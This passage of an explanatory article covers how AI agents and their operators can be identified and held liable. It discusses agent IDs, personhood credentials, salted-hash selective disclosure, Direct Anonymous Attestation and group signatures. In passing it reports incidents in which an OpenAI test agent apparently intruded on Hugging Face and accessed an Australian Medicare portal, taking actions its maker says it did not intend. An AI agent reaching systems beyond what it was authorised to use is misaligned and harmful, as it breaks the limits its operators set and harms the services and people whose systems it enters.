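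The World Bank is working with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that maintains the X.509 certificate standard. In July 2026 the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. The group passes its non-binding reports to standards bodies, so the missing fourth item in the table is unlikely to become an international standard soon. Meanwhile, the World Bank advises governments to try one transaction, from granting authority to withdrawing it.

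### The dispute over compulsory identification

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for agent identification in *IDs for AI Systems*. They propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. A service could check an agent's safety certifications before dealing with it. After an incident, an investigator would know whom to investigate, and somebody affected by a malfunctioning agent would know whom to ask to shut it down. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, for instance by making payments or contacting people. They also describe how large customers and platforms could encourage the use of identifiers, and their argument doesn't depend on a law that covers every agent.

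Such a contact could have helped Hugging Face in July. But a legal duty would affect everyone, and the operators that complied would mostly be those that investigators could have found anyway.

Tracking is the most immediate problem. If Alice's agent shows the same key to an airline, a hotel and a supplier, the three can compare records and follow her company's business. A central list of approved agents collects the same information in one place. In a webinar covered by Biometric Update, Trevor Butterworth and Michael Zureik of Indicio also objected that the company running the list could charge for every check, and that if it failed, every agent on the list would stop working. Indicio sells an alternative, but their objections apply to any service that has to be online for each transaction.

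If agents become the normal way to use a service, people who can't register one are excluded. A person without accepted documents could not register an agent, nor could a sole trader in a country with a poor business register. The World Bank wants public services to keep a non-digital route for people who can't or don't want to use agents. That helps someone applying for a certificate in person, but not a small trader competing with companies that use agents.

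Compulsory identification also makes stolen identities more valuable. A thief who obtains Alice's verified identity could use it at every service that demands one, and each service would record the thief's actions as hers. She would find it harder to deny those actions than if the service had asked only for a password. Each organisation that stores copies of identity documents also gives thieves another place to steal them from.

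Finally, a determined fraudster can obtain a real identity legally, or nearly so, by founding a company with a paid director who knows nothing of its business or by renting the verified account of someone who needs the money. Each credential in the chain is then genuine, and the identity proofing was sound. Investigators reach the director or the account's owner, who may be able to tell them who paid. Requiring a real identity therefore makes the fraud more expensive but does not prevent it.

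*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that an issuer give each person at most one credential, which lets the holder prove to a service that they are a real person without disclosing who they are. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service and keeps it across visits, so a ticket seller could limit each person to two agents without collecting passports. The credential doesn't prove authority to spend a company's money, so the supplier would still need Alice's mandate. People can also still rent out their credentials.

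The supplier would do best to base the identification it requires on what the agent is trying to do. It can let any agent read its price list, but require a persistent pseudonym before it reserves goods and a named operator before it sells on credit. A general duty to identify every agent would have most of the drawbacks above and would add little benefit when an agent is only reading prices.

### Proving something without showing everything

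Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal some of its contents and withhold the rest. In one common method, the freight company gives Alice a credential that contains hashes in place of the facts:

```
h1 = H(salt1 + "employer: freight company")
h2 = H(salt2 + "name: Alice")
h3 = H(salt3 + "role: payments clerk")

signed with SK_company: { h1, h2, h3, PK_alice }
```

The salts are random values that the company generates and gives to Alice with the credential. To show a supplier her employer and role, she sends *salt1*, *salt3* and the two facts. The supplier recomputes *h1* and *h3*, finds them in the credential and checks the company's signature. It can't work out her name from *h2* because she hasn't sent *salt2*. If the company had hashed her name without a salt, the supplier could hash every name on a staff list until one matched.

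The supplier still sees the same signature, hashes and public key each time. Two suppliers who compare records can recognise the credential from these values without knowing Alice's name. The company can make such matching harder by issuing Alice many copies, each with new salts and a new key, and having her use each copy only once. Some signature schemes also let her prove that she holds a valid signature without showing it. Indicio promises agents an "unlinkable connection" with each business, but this is the vendor's own description of its product.

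Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) applies the second idea to hardware. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) designed it so that a security chip could prove it was genuine without revealing which chip it was, and the industry group behind the TPM adopted it. It works in four steps:

1. The chip creates a secret number *f*.
2. An issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs a credential for *f* without learning *f*.
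3. When a service asks for proof, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it holds a credential for some *f*. It shows neither the credential nor *f*.
4. It also sends a pseudonym, *N* = *b*^*f* mod *p*, where *p* is a public prime number, and proves that it used the same *f*.

The base *b* determines which visits a service can link. If the chip derives *b* from the service's name, *N* is the same on every visit to that service and different at other services. If the chip picks a new random *b* each time, even a single service cannot link two visits. Working out *f* from *N*, or recognising that two pseudonyms with different bases share an *f*, is computationally infeasible.

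This privacy limits what a supplier can do about an agent that causes trouble. The supplier can block the agent's pseudonym *N* but can't warn other suppliers, who see different pseudonyms. If the agent uses random bases, the supplier can't block it at all. Nobody, including the issuer, can recover the chip's identity from the signature. DAA has one defence against stolen secrets, which works only if somebody publishes the leaked *f*. Every service can then compute *b*^*f* and reject any match.

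Group signatures also hide the signer from services, but they restore some accountability because a designated opener can identify who made any given signature.

| Method | Can two services link visits? | Can one service link visits? | Who can name the signer from the signature or credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same named certificate everywhere | Yes | Yes | Every service |
| Selective disclosure with one reused credential | Yes | Yes | The issuer, if it keeps records |
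| DAA with a base for each service | No | Yes | Nobody |
| DAA with random bases | No | No | Nobody |
| Group signature | No | No | The opener |

An opener has to be trustworthy, because a thief or a government that controls it could identify everyone. Dividing its key between two organisations that must both agree to use it makes abuse harder, but also slows investigations.

None of these methods hides what the rest of the interaction reveals. The supplier knows who is paying for invoice 118 because it charges account 2204. Anonymity matters more when Alice's agent compares prices at ten suppliers, but even there the agent's behaviour may identify it. *FP-Agent* (2026) studied whether browser settings and behaviour, which a website can record without a credential or consent, distinguish AI browsing agents from humans and from one another. It collected data from seven agents and from people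 as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum.

### Finding the operator and making it pay

Even when a service knows who the operator is, somebody still has to decide whether the operator is liable. OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July, but The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". In Australia, the prime minister sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Nobody disputed whose agent it was, but when OpenAI appeared before the parliamentary inquiry, the government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law.

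Liability often depends on facts that no credential contains. Criminal offences usually require some kind of knowledge or intent, and OpenAI maintains that its models took actions the company did not intend. A negligence claim would depend on what precautions were reasonable and what harm followed. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* (2026), a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore, treats how Australia's criminal and privacy laws apply to such incidents as an unresolved question.

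A contract can settle much of this in advance. Delta's rule makes the customer responsible for what an agent does in the customer's account. The supplier's contract could make the freight company liable for every payment within a mandate signed by one of its clerks, including payments caused by a forged invoice. The credential chain would then help show that the contract applies. Hugging Face had no such agreement to cover intrusions by test agents, and neither did Services Australia for an agent that never logged in.

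Even with a clear contract, a supplier can recover little from a front company with an empty bank account. The supplier can protect itself by asking for a deposit, insurance or payment in advance. For small purchases, this can replace identification. If an unknown agent pays 120 euros before the goods leave the warehouse and the payment can't be reversed, the supplier can manage without knowing who runs the agent.
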